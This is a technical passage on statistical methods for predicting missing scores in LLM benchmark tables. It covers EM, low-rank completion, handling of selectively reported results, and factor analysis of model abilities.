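Smola tested the method by leaving out a tenth of the models at a time, choosing five benchmarks with the help of the others, and predicting the left-out models' remaining scores from these five. The measure of success is

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors of the benchmark averages),

with both sums taken over all predicted scores. It therefore includes a comparison with the simplest baseline, which predicts the training models' average on every benchmark. An R² of 0 means no improvement over that baseline, and a negative value means that the averages would have been better.

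Smola recommends choosing the benchmarks by a rule called facility location. The rule gives each benchmark a value equal to its highest correlation with any chosen benchmark, counting negative correlations as zero. It then adds benchmarks one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases the total value. On MMLU it always picks the same five subjects, including professional psychology, which is the best stand-in for 27 of the other subjects, and "miscellaneous", which is the best for 21. A second rule, explained variance, picks the benchmarks that would explain the most variance in a joint regression if the estimated correlations were exact.

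| Table | Models × benchmarks | Cells filled | Facility location | Explained variance | Five at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.890 |
| MTEB | 263 × 56 | 77% | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.744 |
| Merged | 118 × 114 | 31% | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress | 83 × 49 | 34% | 0.053 | −0.085 | 0.120 |

The last three columns give R². The merged table combines nine leaderboards. EM estimated the correlations for every table except MMLU.

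On the first three tables, the predictions are far better than the averages. Random sets of five benchmarks do nearly as well as deliberately chosen ones, because most of them capture the few patterns that dominate the scores. The choice matters more when there are fewer benchmarks. On MTEB, facility location beats a random choice by 0.157 with one benchmark and by 0.023 with five.

The merged table is about as empty as BenchPress but much easier to predict, probably because its gaps come in blocks. Each leaderboard ran most of its benchmarks on the same models, so many pairs of benchmarks have plenty of models in common. Two other results fit this explanation. When Smola left out a whole leaderboard or similar group while choosing the five benchmarks, R² on that group averaged only 0.284. Training on a tenth of the merged table's models lowered R² from 0.614 to 0.137.

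### When the fitted correlations mislead

The calculation that the explained-variance rule uses to pick benchmarks also gives the R² to expect if the estimated correlations are exact. On MMLU, the expected R² was 0.921 and the actual R² was 0.920, but on BenchPress they were 0.756 and −0.085.

About 0.19 of the shortfall arose because many of the left-out models had run only some of the five chosen benchmarks. The rest came mainly from wrong correlations. With the missing inputs taken into account, the correlations still implied an R² of 0.57, which would leave 43% of the variance unexplained, but the actual squared errors were 108% of those from using the averages as predictions. Error bars based on the E-step's conditional variance would have been too narrow by a factor of about 1.6. The conditional variance is one of EM's main advantages over simpler ways of filling gaps, but it is accurate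 only if the estimated correlations are.

BenchPress has too little data to estimate this many correlations. A normal distribution over 49 benchmarks has 1,274 means, variances and covariances, and the training models have about 1,240 scores. If the filled cells were spread evenly, two benchmarks would have nine or ten models in common. With nine models, the estimated correlation between two unrelated benchmarks has a standard deviation of about 0.35.

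Smola repeated the BenchPress test with other ways of estimating the correlations:

| Estimate | Facility location | Explained variance | Five at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM, standard settings | 0.053 | −0.085 | 0.120 |
| EM, stopped earlier | 0.210 | 0.147 | 0.150 |
| EM, run for longer | −0.137 | −0.159 | 0.083 |
| EM, correlations reduced by 30% | 0.153 | 0.182 | 0.195 |
| Pairwise correlations, no EM | 0.291 | 0.301 | 0.230 |

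The predictions got worse the longer EM ran, which looks like overfitting. EM started from the pairwise covariances, and each round fitted the training scores more closely, including their noise. Stopping early or reducing the correlations limits the loss of accuracy. But the evidence is weak, because none of these changes made a statistically significant difference to facility location. Smola kept the standard settings to avoid choosing an estimator after seeing the results.

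EM also brought no measurable gain where prediction worked. On the merged table, pairwise correlations gave an R² of 0.619 and EM gave 0.614. On MTEB, no setting changed the result by more than 0.034. For predicting benchmark scores, the safeguards and the number of models seem to matter more than using EM, even though EM uses the data better in theory.

### Two numbers per model

A table with few scores per benchmark calls for a statistical model with fewer parameters. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, the May 2026 version of BenchPress, which is also the name of their prediction method. They argue that the table is effectively rank 2, meaning that two numbers per model and two per benchmark account for the scores, apart from averages and noise.

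Two kinds of evidence support using two factors. First, when known scores were hidden and predicted with different numbers of factors, the error was smallest with two. Second, in parts of the table with no gaps, the two strongest patterns explained 97.6% of the variance for a block of 42 models and 4 benchmarks, and 91.2% for a block of 11 models and 7 benchmarks. The second kind of evidence is weaker than it sounds, because four benchmarks can have at most four patterns, and the complete blocks consist of the most popular benchmarks.

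The first factor ranks models by general strength, and all 133 benchmarks depend on it in the same direction. The second separates long-context and coding benchmarks from competition mathematics and web search by agents. More than two factors may exist, even though two predict best. Smola needed six to explain 90% of the variance on MTEB and eight on the merged table. A third factor may be real but too poorly measured in a sparse table to help with prediction.

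Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared twelve methods, combined with seven ways of rescaling the scores. One method, Soft-Impute, works in a loop:

1. Fill the gaps with starting values.
2. Find the table of rank 2 that is closest to the filled-in table, using a singular value decomposition.
3. Replace the values in the gaps with those from the rank-2 table, leave the known scores as they are, and return to the second step.

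The method they chose is alternating least squares. It first converts a percentage s to log(s / (100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100, and standardises each benchmark. The prediction for model i on benchmark j is then

x̂ᵢⱼ = x̄ᵢ + x̄ⱼ − x̄ + uᵢ · vⱼ,

where x̄ᵢ is the model's average, x̄ⱼ the benchmark's average, x̄ the overall average, and uᵢ and vⱼ contain two numbers each. The algorithm looks for the u and v that minimise

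Σ (xᵢⱼ − x̂ᵢⱼ)² + λ (Σ |uᵢ|² + Σ |vⱼ|²),

where the first sum covers only the filled cells and the penalty λ is 0.1. If all the v are fixed, finding each u is an ordinary regression with a penalty, and the reverse also holds, so the algorithm alternates between the two. It estimates about 650 numbers, counting the averages, from 2,604 scores.

To test the methods, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the data. Alternating least squares had a median error of 4.6 points, almost the same as the best regression methods, some of which did not predict every score. Using benchmark averages as predictions was worse. No version of that approach made the top fifteen in the ranking used to choose the settings, so its median error there was at least 6.1 points, compared with 5.2 for the chosen method. They also used the language model GPT-5.5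 to predict each hidden score from the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points when the prompt concealed the names of models and benchmarks. With the names included, the error was 3.5 points, but GPT-5.5 may have memorised some of the published results.

### What these methods share with EM

Like EM, both algorithms alternate between inferring unknown quantities and refitting the model. Soft-Impute fills the gaps with best guesses and then treats those guesses as observed scores, which leaves out their conditional variance.

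For alternating least squares, one can write the difference down exactly. Let rᵢⱼ be a score after subtracting the averages. With v fixed, the update for a model is

uᵢ = (Σⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Σⱼ vⱼ rᵢⱼ.

In a factor model with standard normal abilities and the same noise variance on every benchmark, the E-step gives the same formula for a model's expected abilities, with the noise variance in place of λ. The updates for a benchmark differ:

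least squares: vⱼ = (Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Σᵢ uᵢ rᵢⱼ,

EM: vⱼ = (Σᵢ (uᵢuᵢᵀ + Cᵢ))⁻¹ Σᵢ uᵢ rᵢⱼ.

Here Cᵢ is the conditional covariance of the abilities of model i. Alternating least squares replaces the sum of these covariances with a constant. The constant also prevents extreme values, but it doesn't depend on how much is known about each model. With one ability, loadings of 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.36, the conditional variance is 0.10 for a model with five scores and 0.018 for a model with 31, the average number in this table. EM gives less weight to a model whose abilities are uncertain. Alternating least squares treats both models' estimates as equally exact and produces no error bars.

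The method also differs from the conditional mean because it uses the model's average. Suppose a model has one known score, two standard deviations above the benchmark's average. The model's average is then also 2, which leaves no residual for the other terms to fit, so the method predicts two standard deviations above average on every benchmark. The conditional mean would be lower, about 1.6 on a benchmark that has a correlation of 0.8 with the known one.

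### New models and the two verdicts on BenchPress

A stricter test is to predict scores for models released after the others in the table. For each of 27 such models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted the method only to models released earlier and revealed a few of the new model's scores, chosen at random. The median prediction error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

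These figures understate the error because they count the known scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 30 scores and five are known, the median over all 30 falls near the tenth-smallest of the 25 errors on the unknown scores. With ten known, it falls near the fifth-smallest of 20, so only about a quarter of the real predictions are that accurate. The median error of 3.93 points for their best set of five benchmarks also includes these zeros, and they chose that set using the same table.

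The contrast with Smola's R² of about zero has several causes. Smola used an April 2026 version of the table, with 49 benchmarks and about 1,370 scores, roughly half as many as in the May version. Smola's test also provides less information about each test model. In the 4.6-point test, a model with 31 scores keeps about 15 of them, and these also help to fit the method. In Smola's test, the model plays no part in the fitting and has at most five known scores, often fewer.

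The measures also differ: a few large errors barely change the median error but can greatly lower R², which is based on squared errors. Suppose nine of ten predictions are off by 3 points and the tenth by 40. The median error is 3, but the average squared error is 168. If the benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 13 points, predicting the average score every time would give about the same squared error, so R² would be about zero.

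The choice of method probably explains less of the contrast. Smola also ran two low-rank methods on the same BenchPress splits, using the five benchmarks that facility location chose. The original form of Soft-Impute, which shrinks the patterns it keeps, reached an R² of 0.179. The unshrunk form, which resembles the version described above, reached 0.022. Neither differed significantly from the correlation method's 0.053. On the other three tables, both low-rank methods scored lower than the correlation method.

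So both verdicts can be correct. For a model with a dozen or more scores, predictions of missing scores in the BenchPress table are typically within about five points. For a new model with five scores or fewer, the typical error may still look acceptable, but large errors are common enough that the predictions are no better than the averages.

### A pretrained model for completing tables

Every method so far learns from a single score table. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a neural network, MatrixFormer, on more than a million artificial tables with different structures and patterns of gaps. Given a new table, the network fills all the gaps in one pass, without being fitted to that table. In each of eight rounds, it passes information between the cells in each row and then between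 the cells in each column. For each gap it outputs a probability distribution, whose mean is the prediction.

Saha and colleagues tested MatrixFormer on Smola's four tables, with up to 15 known scores per left-out model. The table below shows the root mean squared errors with 15 known scores, in standard deviations of the benchmark.

| Table | Correlation method | MatrixFormer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.271 | 0.290 |
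| MTEB | 0.401 | 0.405 |
| Merged | 0.717 | 0.608 |
| BenchPress | 1.179 | 0.907 |

On the two fuller tables, both methods are far better than the benchmark averages, and the simple formula does as well as the network or slightly better. The network does better on the sparse tables. On BenchPress, the correlation method's error is again close to that of the averages, while MatrixFormer's squared error is about 40% lower. This makes sense if the network learned from the artificial tables what score tables tend to look like, which is most useful when few scores are known.

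Some of its lead depends on how the methods were tested. Saha and colleagues chose the known benchmarks by mutual information, and Smola's method did much worse on the merged table with this rule than with facility location. One of the ten splits also inflates the difference on that table. In that split, the rule picked a benchmark on which only two training models had scores, and a left-out model scored 15 standard deviations above their average. Without that split, the two methods' errors are 0.637 and 0.602. With five known scores, their errors on the merged table are close, at 0.788 and 0.763.

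Pretraining alone does not guarantee good predictions. Smola tried TabImpute, an earlier network by many of the same researchers. Its R² on the merged table was 0.060, compared with 0.614 for the correlation method. MatrixFormer's probability distributions could in principle provide the error bars that low-rank methods lack, but Saha and colleagues leave testing them to future work.

### When to trust a prediction

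Average errors hide large differences between cells. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that the typical error for one model can be about 40 times that for another. To find out why, they removed parts of the table and checked whether the predictions got worse.

Predictions are better if the benchmark has scores from many models and at least one other benchmark correlates with it at 0.85 or more. They are also better if the model has many scores, closely resembles another model in the table, and can be compared with recent models. Wide differences between models make a benchmark harder to predict. A shared topic or developer matters less. Removing all benchmarks of the same category made no detectable difference, so a mathematics score isn't safe to predict just because the table contains other mathematics benchmarks.

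Zeng and Papailiopoulos used these findings to give each prediction a risk score. A small statistical model estimates the likely error from the amount of supporting data and how much several prediction methods disagree. The median error was 1.83 points for the 20% of hidden scores with the lowest risk, and 3.1 points for the 60% with the lowest risk. A laboratory could accept the low-risk predictions and run the benchmarks for the rest.

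How accurate a prediction needs to be also depends on its purpose. Predicted scores ranked two models correctly on a benchmark in 83.8% of all pairs and in 92.1% of pairs at least five points apart. A five-point error matters little when choosing which of many versions to test further, but it matters a great deal if it could make a model just above a safety threshold appear to be just below it.

Scores are harder to predict for new types of benchmark and model. On MTEB, five benchmarks chosen without regard to a type of task predicted scores on that type no better than five random ones. When Smola left out all MTEB models from one developer, R² ranged from 0.318 to 0.868, depending on the developer.

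Progress over time can make predictions look too accurate in such tests. One of Smola's experiments used models released before January 2025 to predict the scores of later ones in a table compiled by Epoch AI. Measured against the old models' averages, R² was 0.635. But the later models were much stronger, so those averages were a very weak baseline, and any method that captured the general improvement would beat them. Measured against the new models' own averages, R² was −0.963. The predictions reflected the general improvement but failed to distinguish the new models from one another. Tests of predictions for new releases should therefore use both baselines.

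A test that hides known scores should hide them in the same pattern as the missing scores the method will predict. If the aim is to predict new models from five scores, the test should hold out whole models and reveal only five scores for each. Even this test can only use published scores, and the error on unpublished ones may differ if developers withhold poor results.

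## When results are missing for a reason

A score may be missing from a table because of its value. For example, a developer may have run the benchmark, disliked the result and left it out of the release announcement. EM as described so far does not account for this, and how much that matters depends on why the scores are missing.

### Three kinds of missingness

Donald Rubin sorted the possible reasons into three kinds in 1976:

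| Kind | Whether a result is missing depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing in the table, filled or empty | To save money, an evaluator runs a random fifth of the tasks on each model |
| Missing at random | Only results that are in the table | A developer runs a hard test only on models that score above 50 on an easy one, and publishes all the easy scores |
| Missing not at random | The missing result itself, even after taking the observed results into account | A developer runs a test and withholds a poor score |

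The term "missing at random" is misleading, because such gaps can follow a strict rule. The kind of missingness also depends on what the table contains. If the developer in the second example kept the easy scores secret, a gap on the hard test would suggest a poor result even after accounting for every visible score, so the hard scores would be missing not at random.

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) tests all three kinds of gap on simulated tables of passes and fails. Its random gaps stand for slow connections, rate limits and refusals by the model. Refusals are a doubtful example, since whether a model refuses depends on the question. For the non-random gaps, the simulation deletes every failure on certain items. On those tables mirt, a widely used program for item response models, returned no estimates. One likely reason is that an item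 with only passes left has no finite difficulty.

### When EM can ignore the gaps

Write yₒ for the observed scores, yₘ for the missing ones and r for the pattern of filled and empty cells. The parameters θ describe the scores, and φ describes how the gaps arise. The pattern is part of the data too, so the full likelihood is

P(yₒ, r | θ, φ) = ∫ P(yₒ, yₘ | θ) · P(r | yₒ, yₘ, φ) dyₘ.

If the scores are missing at random, the second factor does not contain yₘ and can move outside the integral:

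P(yₒ, r | θ, φ) = P(r | yₒ, φ) · P(yₒ | θ).

The logarithm of this product is a sum whose first term does not contain θ. The θ that maximises P(yₒ | θ), which EM is used to find, therefore also maximises the full likelihood. If scores are missing completely at random, the first factor is P(r | φ) and the same argument applies. This argument requires θ and φ to be separate parameters, so that knowing how the gaps arise gives no information about the scores.

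For example, suppose scores on benchmarks A and B are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and developers run B only on models that are above average on A. The observed B scores then average 0.64 instead of 0, and their correlation with A is only 0.63. But the rule doesn't change the regression of B on A, because it selects models only by their A scores. EM combines this regression with the A scores of all models and, given enough data, recovers the average of 0 and the correlation of 0.8. This requires extending a straight line to models below average on A, none of which ran B. If the real relationship bends there, the estimates will be wrong even though the scores are missing at random.

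When scores are missing not at random, the second factor contains yₘ and has to stay inside the integral. A correct E-step would weight each possible value of the missing scores in proportion to

P(yₘ | yₒ, θ) · P(r | yₒ, yₘ, φ).

Standard EM uses only the first factor. The algorithm could include the second, but someone would have to specify it.

### A withheld score

In the five-model example, the fifth model scored 50 on benchmark A, and EM predicted a B score of 75 with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Suppose the developer had run B, got a score of 55 and not published it. The table would look the same as if nobody had run B, so EM would still predict 75 with the same standard deviation. The real score would be about nine standard deviations below the prediction. Even with the larger standard deviation of 3.5, which allows for uncertainty about the regression line, it would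 be almost six standard deviations below.

Publishing the 55 would also have changed the estimated slope of the line from 1.4 to 1.0, the average on B from 47 to 43, and the residual variance from 5 to 36. Withholding one poor score thus raises the predictions for other strong models and makes those predictions look far more certain than they are.

Adding more models to the table does not remove the bias from selective reporting. If scores on a benchmark are standard normal and developers publish only those above 0, the published scores have a mean of 0.80 instead of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.60 instead of 1. As the number of models grows, the mean estimated from the published scores converges to 0.80.

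Scores on another benchmark help, but only in part. Suppose A and B again have a correlation of 0.8, every model has an A score, and developers publish a B score only if it is above 0:

| Score on A | Share with a published B score | Average B score, all models | Average published B score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9% | −0.80 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 91% | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The published average is 0.11 too high for strong models and 1.08 too high for weak ones, because the few weak models with a published B score did unusually well on B.

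### Gaps in real score tables

Cai and colleagues have gaps in their data because they join two versions of a leaderboard that share only 98 models. They assume that, given a model's abilities, the gaps are independent of its scores. They concede that their estimates could be biased if the gaps depend on unobserved results on particular benchmarks, and that the shared models may reduce this bias but cannot rule it out.

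Even if their assumption holds, the gaps are not quite ignorable. Ability is unobserved, so scores whose absence depends on it are missing not at random. The resulting bias shrinks as the visible scores determine ability more precisely. Suppose a developer runs a hard benchmark only on models whose true ability is above average, judging this from private trials, and all benchmarks have a loading of 0.8. Among models whose other scores imply exactly average ability, those that ran the hard benchmark will on average score higher on it than those other scores predict. The difference is 0.38 standard deviations for models with one other score, 0.20 with five, and 0.09 with 31.

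In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola says scores are unlikely to be missing at random, because a model's age, provider and popularity affect which benchmarks it is tested on. Smola's statistical model is a normal distribution over scores alone, but an analyst could add age and provider, which are public. Gaps that depend only on those two variables would then be ignorable.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) dropped the 181 of 4,576 Open LLM Leaderboard models that lacked complete results, because the gaps had no apparent relationship to model size, publication date or overall performance. This check can detect gaps that depend on observed variables, but not gaps that depend on the missing results themselves. The leaderboard ran the tests itself, so developers had less opportunity to withhold a score.

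Developers have more control over the results they report themselves. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs with results, only one party had reported any. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Favourable reporting could explain some of these differences, but so could different test settings, and at least one basic setting was missing from the record for 96.5% of the results.

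Favourable reporting can also carry over into a compiled table. When sources disagree, Zeng and Papailiopoulos use the score from the developer's release announcement if there is one, and independent leaderboards only as a last resort, although they warn that developers' scores may be too optimistic.

### Models that never appear

Sometimes a model's whole row of results is missing. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and choose which scores to make public. They counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to Llama 4's release.

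To see how much a developer could gain, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.)

The 17-point gap between the identical copies is within the margins of error, which were about ±21 points. But a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from this chance variation. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score more than 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead would be genuine.

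A similar error arises even when nobody withholds results, because the top model in any ranking probably owes part of its lead to luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that luck accounts for 0.9 points of the 79.2% scored by the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified. Their correction is based on published results, so it does not cover versions tested in private.

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which studies how design choices affect language models, has the same limitation. It corrects for the extra attention that noisy results attract when they are large, but it calls designs "inherently unobservable" if they did so badly that nobody reported them. None of these studies measures how far withheld benchmark scores fall below published ones.

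### Modelling the decision to publish

One remedy is to add an equation for publication. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known selection model in the 1970s. It has two parts:

score: y = f(x) + e,

publication: the score appears if g(x, v) + u > 0.

Here x is what we know about the model, such as its other scores, and v is an instrument, a variable that affects publication but not the score. The errors e and u are normally distributed with standard deviations of σ and 1, and ρ is their correlation. If ρ is zero, the scores are missing at random. If it is positive, scores that are better than expected are more likely to appear, and the average published score is

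f(x) + ρσ · h(g),

where h(g) is the standard normal density at g divided by the probability of a value below g.

The earlier table, in which developers publish only B scores above 0, is the case with ρ = 1, σ = 0.6 and g = 0.8x/0.6. At an A score of 1, g is 1.33 and h is 0.18, so the average published score is 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.91, as in the table. One can fit the model by maximising a likelihood in which each empty cell contributes the probability that its score would not be published. A simpler method first estimates the publication equation, then includes h as an extra variable in a regression of the published scores.

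The instrument matters because h also depends on x. The published averages in that table, 0.28, 0.48 and 0.91, could come from selective reporting, or from complete reporting of scores that level off among weak models. Only the assumptions of a straight line and a normal distribution distinguish the two explanations. An instrument lets us compare models with the same x but different chances of publication. Suppose a rule forced a random half of developers to publish everything. Among models with an A score of 0, the average published B score would be 0 in that half and 0.48 in the other, which would show that the other half reported selectively.

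Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested such corrections in a simulation. Neural networks learned a curve from a pool of 2,000 points, about half of them visible, with ρ = 0.9 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The results below are for the regions where a point had at most a 30% chance of being visible:

| Method | Instrument available | Size of the bias | Coverage of 90% intervals |
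|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Yes | 0.44 | 64% |
| Reweighting | Yes | 0.68 | 43% |
| Heckman, two steps | Yes | 0.00 | 89% |
| Heckman, two steps | No | 0.78 | 40% |
| Heckman, full likelihood | No | 0.58 | 85% |

Reweighting, a standard remedy when data are missing at random, gives each visible point a weight of one divided by its chance of being visible. Here it did worse than no correction, even with the exact probabilities, because it gave the most weight to points that only unusually favourable noise had made visible. Without an instrument, the full-likelihood method's estimates are far off, and its coverage is close to 90% only because its intervals are very wide.

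Howe then applied the Heckman model to Papers with Code, a website that collected results from machine-learning papers until 2025. For each type of task, the data covered the eight datasets with the most reported results. Both equations used a method's results on other datasets and the identity of the dataset, so there was no instrument. In 8 of the 13 fits, the estimate of ρ was at the boundary, 1 or −1. This probably happened because the data contain too little information about ρ, not because the unexplained part of a score completely determines whether a paper reports it, as those values would imply.

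The other fits disagree even on the direction of the effect. The estimate for a relabelled version of the ImageNet image test was 0.87, which suggests that good results are more likely to appear in papers. The estimate for machine translation was −0.90, which would mean that results worse than expected are more likely to appear. The fits therefore do not give a usable measure of selective reporting.

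Howe suggests conference page limits and dataset release dates as possible instruments. Page limits are plausible, since they restrict how many results fit in a paper without changing the scores. Release dates are riskier. They determine which methods could have used a dataset, but newer methods also tend to score higher, so the statistical model would have to account for a method's age.

### Assuming a difference and varying it

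Pattern-mixture models split the problem differently. A selection model describes how the score affects publication, whereas a pattern-mixture model gives published and unpublished scores separate distributions:

P(y, r) = P(r) · P(y | r).

The published scores determine one of these distributions. Nothing in the table determines the other, so the analyst has to state how it differs, for instance by assuming that unpublished scores are δ points lower than EM predicts. In the five-model example, this gives:

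| δ | B score of the fifth model | Average on B | Slope of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 47 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 65 | 45 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 55 | 43 | 1.0 |

A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation for many values of δ to find where a conclusion changes. The best published B score is 60, so the claim that the fifth model is best on B holds if δ is below 15. Readers can then judge whether a 15-point shortfall is plausible. Some limit on δ is necessary, because a sparse table supports few conclusions without one. If all scores are percentages and 23.3% of the cells are filled, as in the table of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, the average over all cells could lie anywhere in a 77-point range.

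*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) applies this approach to private testing. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions of a model, none of them better than a rival's. If the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one version would beat the rival significantly at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75%. But versions of the same model tend to fail on the same tasks, which makes a win by chance less likely. In the scenarios that Yang and Chen examined, 27 correlated versions had the same effect as 5 to 19 independent ones.

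Outsiders don't know how many versions a developer tested or how strongly the versions' scores correlate. Yang and Chen therefore assume a minimum correlation and calculate the largest number of versions at which a published lead would still be significant. Repeating this for different correlations gives a curve for each lead.

They checked 394 cases on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard in which one model ranked directly above another. In 391 of them, the lead was not significant even assuming the developer had tested only one version. The third-ranked model's lead was significant under that assumption, but would not be if its developer had tested three versions. For most of these rankings, ordinary sampling error is a bigger problem than hidden versions.

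### Why hiding known scores is not enough

BenchPress's median error of 4.6 points comes from a test that hid known scores. Tests of this kind measure how well a method predicts scores that somebody chose to publish.

In the five-model example, hiding each of the four known B scores in turn and predicting it from the other three gives errors between 3.3 and 4.3 points, while the error on the withheld score is 20 points. The test would have given the same result if the developer had withheld a 95 or had never run the benchmark. Selective reporting can make a method look more accurate, because published scores vary less than the full set.

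Prediction intervals from such tests have the same weakness. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calibrate their intervals so that about 90% of hidden published scores fall inside. The intervals will also contain about 90% of unpublished scores only if the prediction errors on those scores are similar.

Another option is to hide mainly poor scores, as *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* does. This shows how a method would perform under a particular rule for withholding results, but not whether developers follow that rule. Comparing how well statistical models fit the table can't show this either. Molenberghs and colleagues proved in 2008 that for every model in which data are missing not at random, there is one in which they are missing at random that fits the observed data equally well. The two models can predict different values for the empty cells, so choosing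 between them requires information from outside the table.

### Running a random sample of the missing tests

The most direct way to get that information is to pick some empty cells at random, run those benchmarks and compare the scores with the predictions. Random selection makes these cells representative of all the empty cells, whatever caused the gaps. The average shortfall is an estimate of δ, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the prediction errors divided by the square root of the number of tests. If that standard deviation is 10 points, 25 tests give a standard error of 2 points and 100 tests give 1 point.

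Running 25 tests would cost about $12,000 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's rate of about $500 per cell. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table has 8,568 empty cells, so testing a random sample would be far cheaper than filling them all. A larger sample would also allow separate estimates of δ for different developers or types of benchmark.

The new tests may use different software from the published ones, so evaluators should also rerun a random sample of the filled cells. Suppose the new scores average 3 points below the published scores in the filled cells and 8 points below the predictions in the empty ones. The different test conditions, or favourable reporting in the filled cells, would then account for about 3 of the 8 points, leaving an estimate of 5 points for δ. Evaluators must also record runs that crash or that a model refuses to complete, because dropping them could make the sample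 selective again.

Outsiders cannot run tests on models that developers have retired or never released. For private versions on a leaderboard, Singh and colleagues propose that the operator publish the score of every version submitted, with no option to retract it, and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three.

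## What the estimated abilities mean

Even a complete table of honestly reported scores doesn't establish what a fitted latent variable is. It could be a real ability that produces AI models' scores on many tests, or only a summary of which scores tend to rise and fall together. If a statistical model has more than one latent variable, or factor, the scores usually don't even determine which factors to use.

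### Rotation and naming

With two abilities, the expected score of model i on benchmark j is

μⱼ + aⱼzᵢ₁ + bⱼzᵢ₂,

where zᵢ₁ and zᵢ₂ are uncorrelated abilities with a variance of 1, and aⱼ and bⱼ are the benchmark's loadings. Now pick any angle θ and define new abilities and loadings:

z′ᵢ₁ = zᵢ₁ cos θ + zᵢ₂ sin θ,  z′ᵢ₂ = −zᵢ₁ sin θ + zᵢ₂ cos θ,

a′ⱼ = aⱼ cos θ + bⱼ sin θ,  b′ⱼ = −aⱼ sin θ + bⱼ cos θ.

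Multiplying out and using cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 gives a′ⱼz′ᵢ₁ + b′ⱼz′ᵢ₂ = aⱼzᵢ₁ + bⱼzᵢ₂, so every expected score stays the same. The new abilities are also uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, so if abilities are normally distributed, the likelihood stays the same too.

In this invented example, the right-hand loadings come from rotating the left-hand ones by 45 degrees and reversing the sign of the second factor:

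| Benchmark | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 1, rotated | Factor 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Geometry | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| History | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Law | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

Both versions imply a correlation of 0.65 between algebra and geometry and 0.33 between algebra and history. On the left, factor 1 looks like a general ability and accounts for 75% of the variance that the benchmarks share. On the right, the factors are a mathematical ability and a humanities ability, which account for 50% each, and there is no general ability. So when a study with several factors reports that one dominates, the finding may partly reflect the choice of axes.

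Researchers choose the axes by adding an assumption. They can use anchor benchmarks, as Cai and colleagues do, or assume sparsity, meaning that each test draws on few abilities. Huang and Gu consider sparsity natural for language models because each question should test only a few capabilities. Varimax looks for a sparse solution by choosing the rotation at which the squared loadings within each factor differ most. In the example, the squared loadings are equal within each left-hand factor, so Varimax would select the right-hand version over the left. But if every question also draws on some general ability, Varimax tends to spread that ability across the specific factors. Researchers can also use theory to decide in advance which loadings are zero, then test whether the resulting correlations match the data.

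The data can occasionally determine the axes. Huang and Gu show that Varimax can recover the original axes if the abilities are independent and heavy-tailed. The heavy tails are needed because a cloud of uncorrelated, normally distributed points looks the same from every direction.

Someone then has to name the factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, had two language models propose names from summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings. The factor named "precision and fidelity" covers both judging summaries and symbolic arithmetic. The name is a guess about what these tasks have in common and does not affect the fit.

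### From one ability to eight

The first factor analysis of language models, by Burnell and colleagues in 2023, covered 29 models released between June 2021 and January 2023. According to Kearns, they found three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The fit fell short of the usual standards, as they expected with so few models. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac started from a theory of human cognitive abilities, but the division of tasks based on it did not fit the data. They settled on a general factor behind every test, which accounted for 66% of the variance, and a narrower factor for reading, writing and subject knowledge.

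Later studies disagree just as much. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. Maimon and colleagues found eight, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, preferred a model with a general ability plus one specific ability for each benchmark.

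| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for the number | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | Tasks from HELM, a benchmark collection | Comparison with random data | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | Open LLM Leaderboard tasks | Fit of proposed structures | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Eigenvalues above 1, 85% of variance | 8 |
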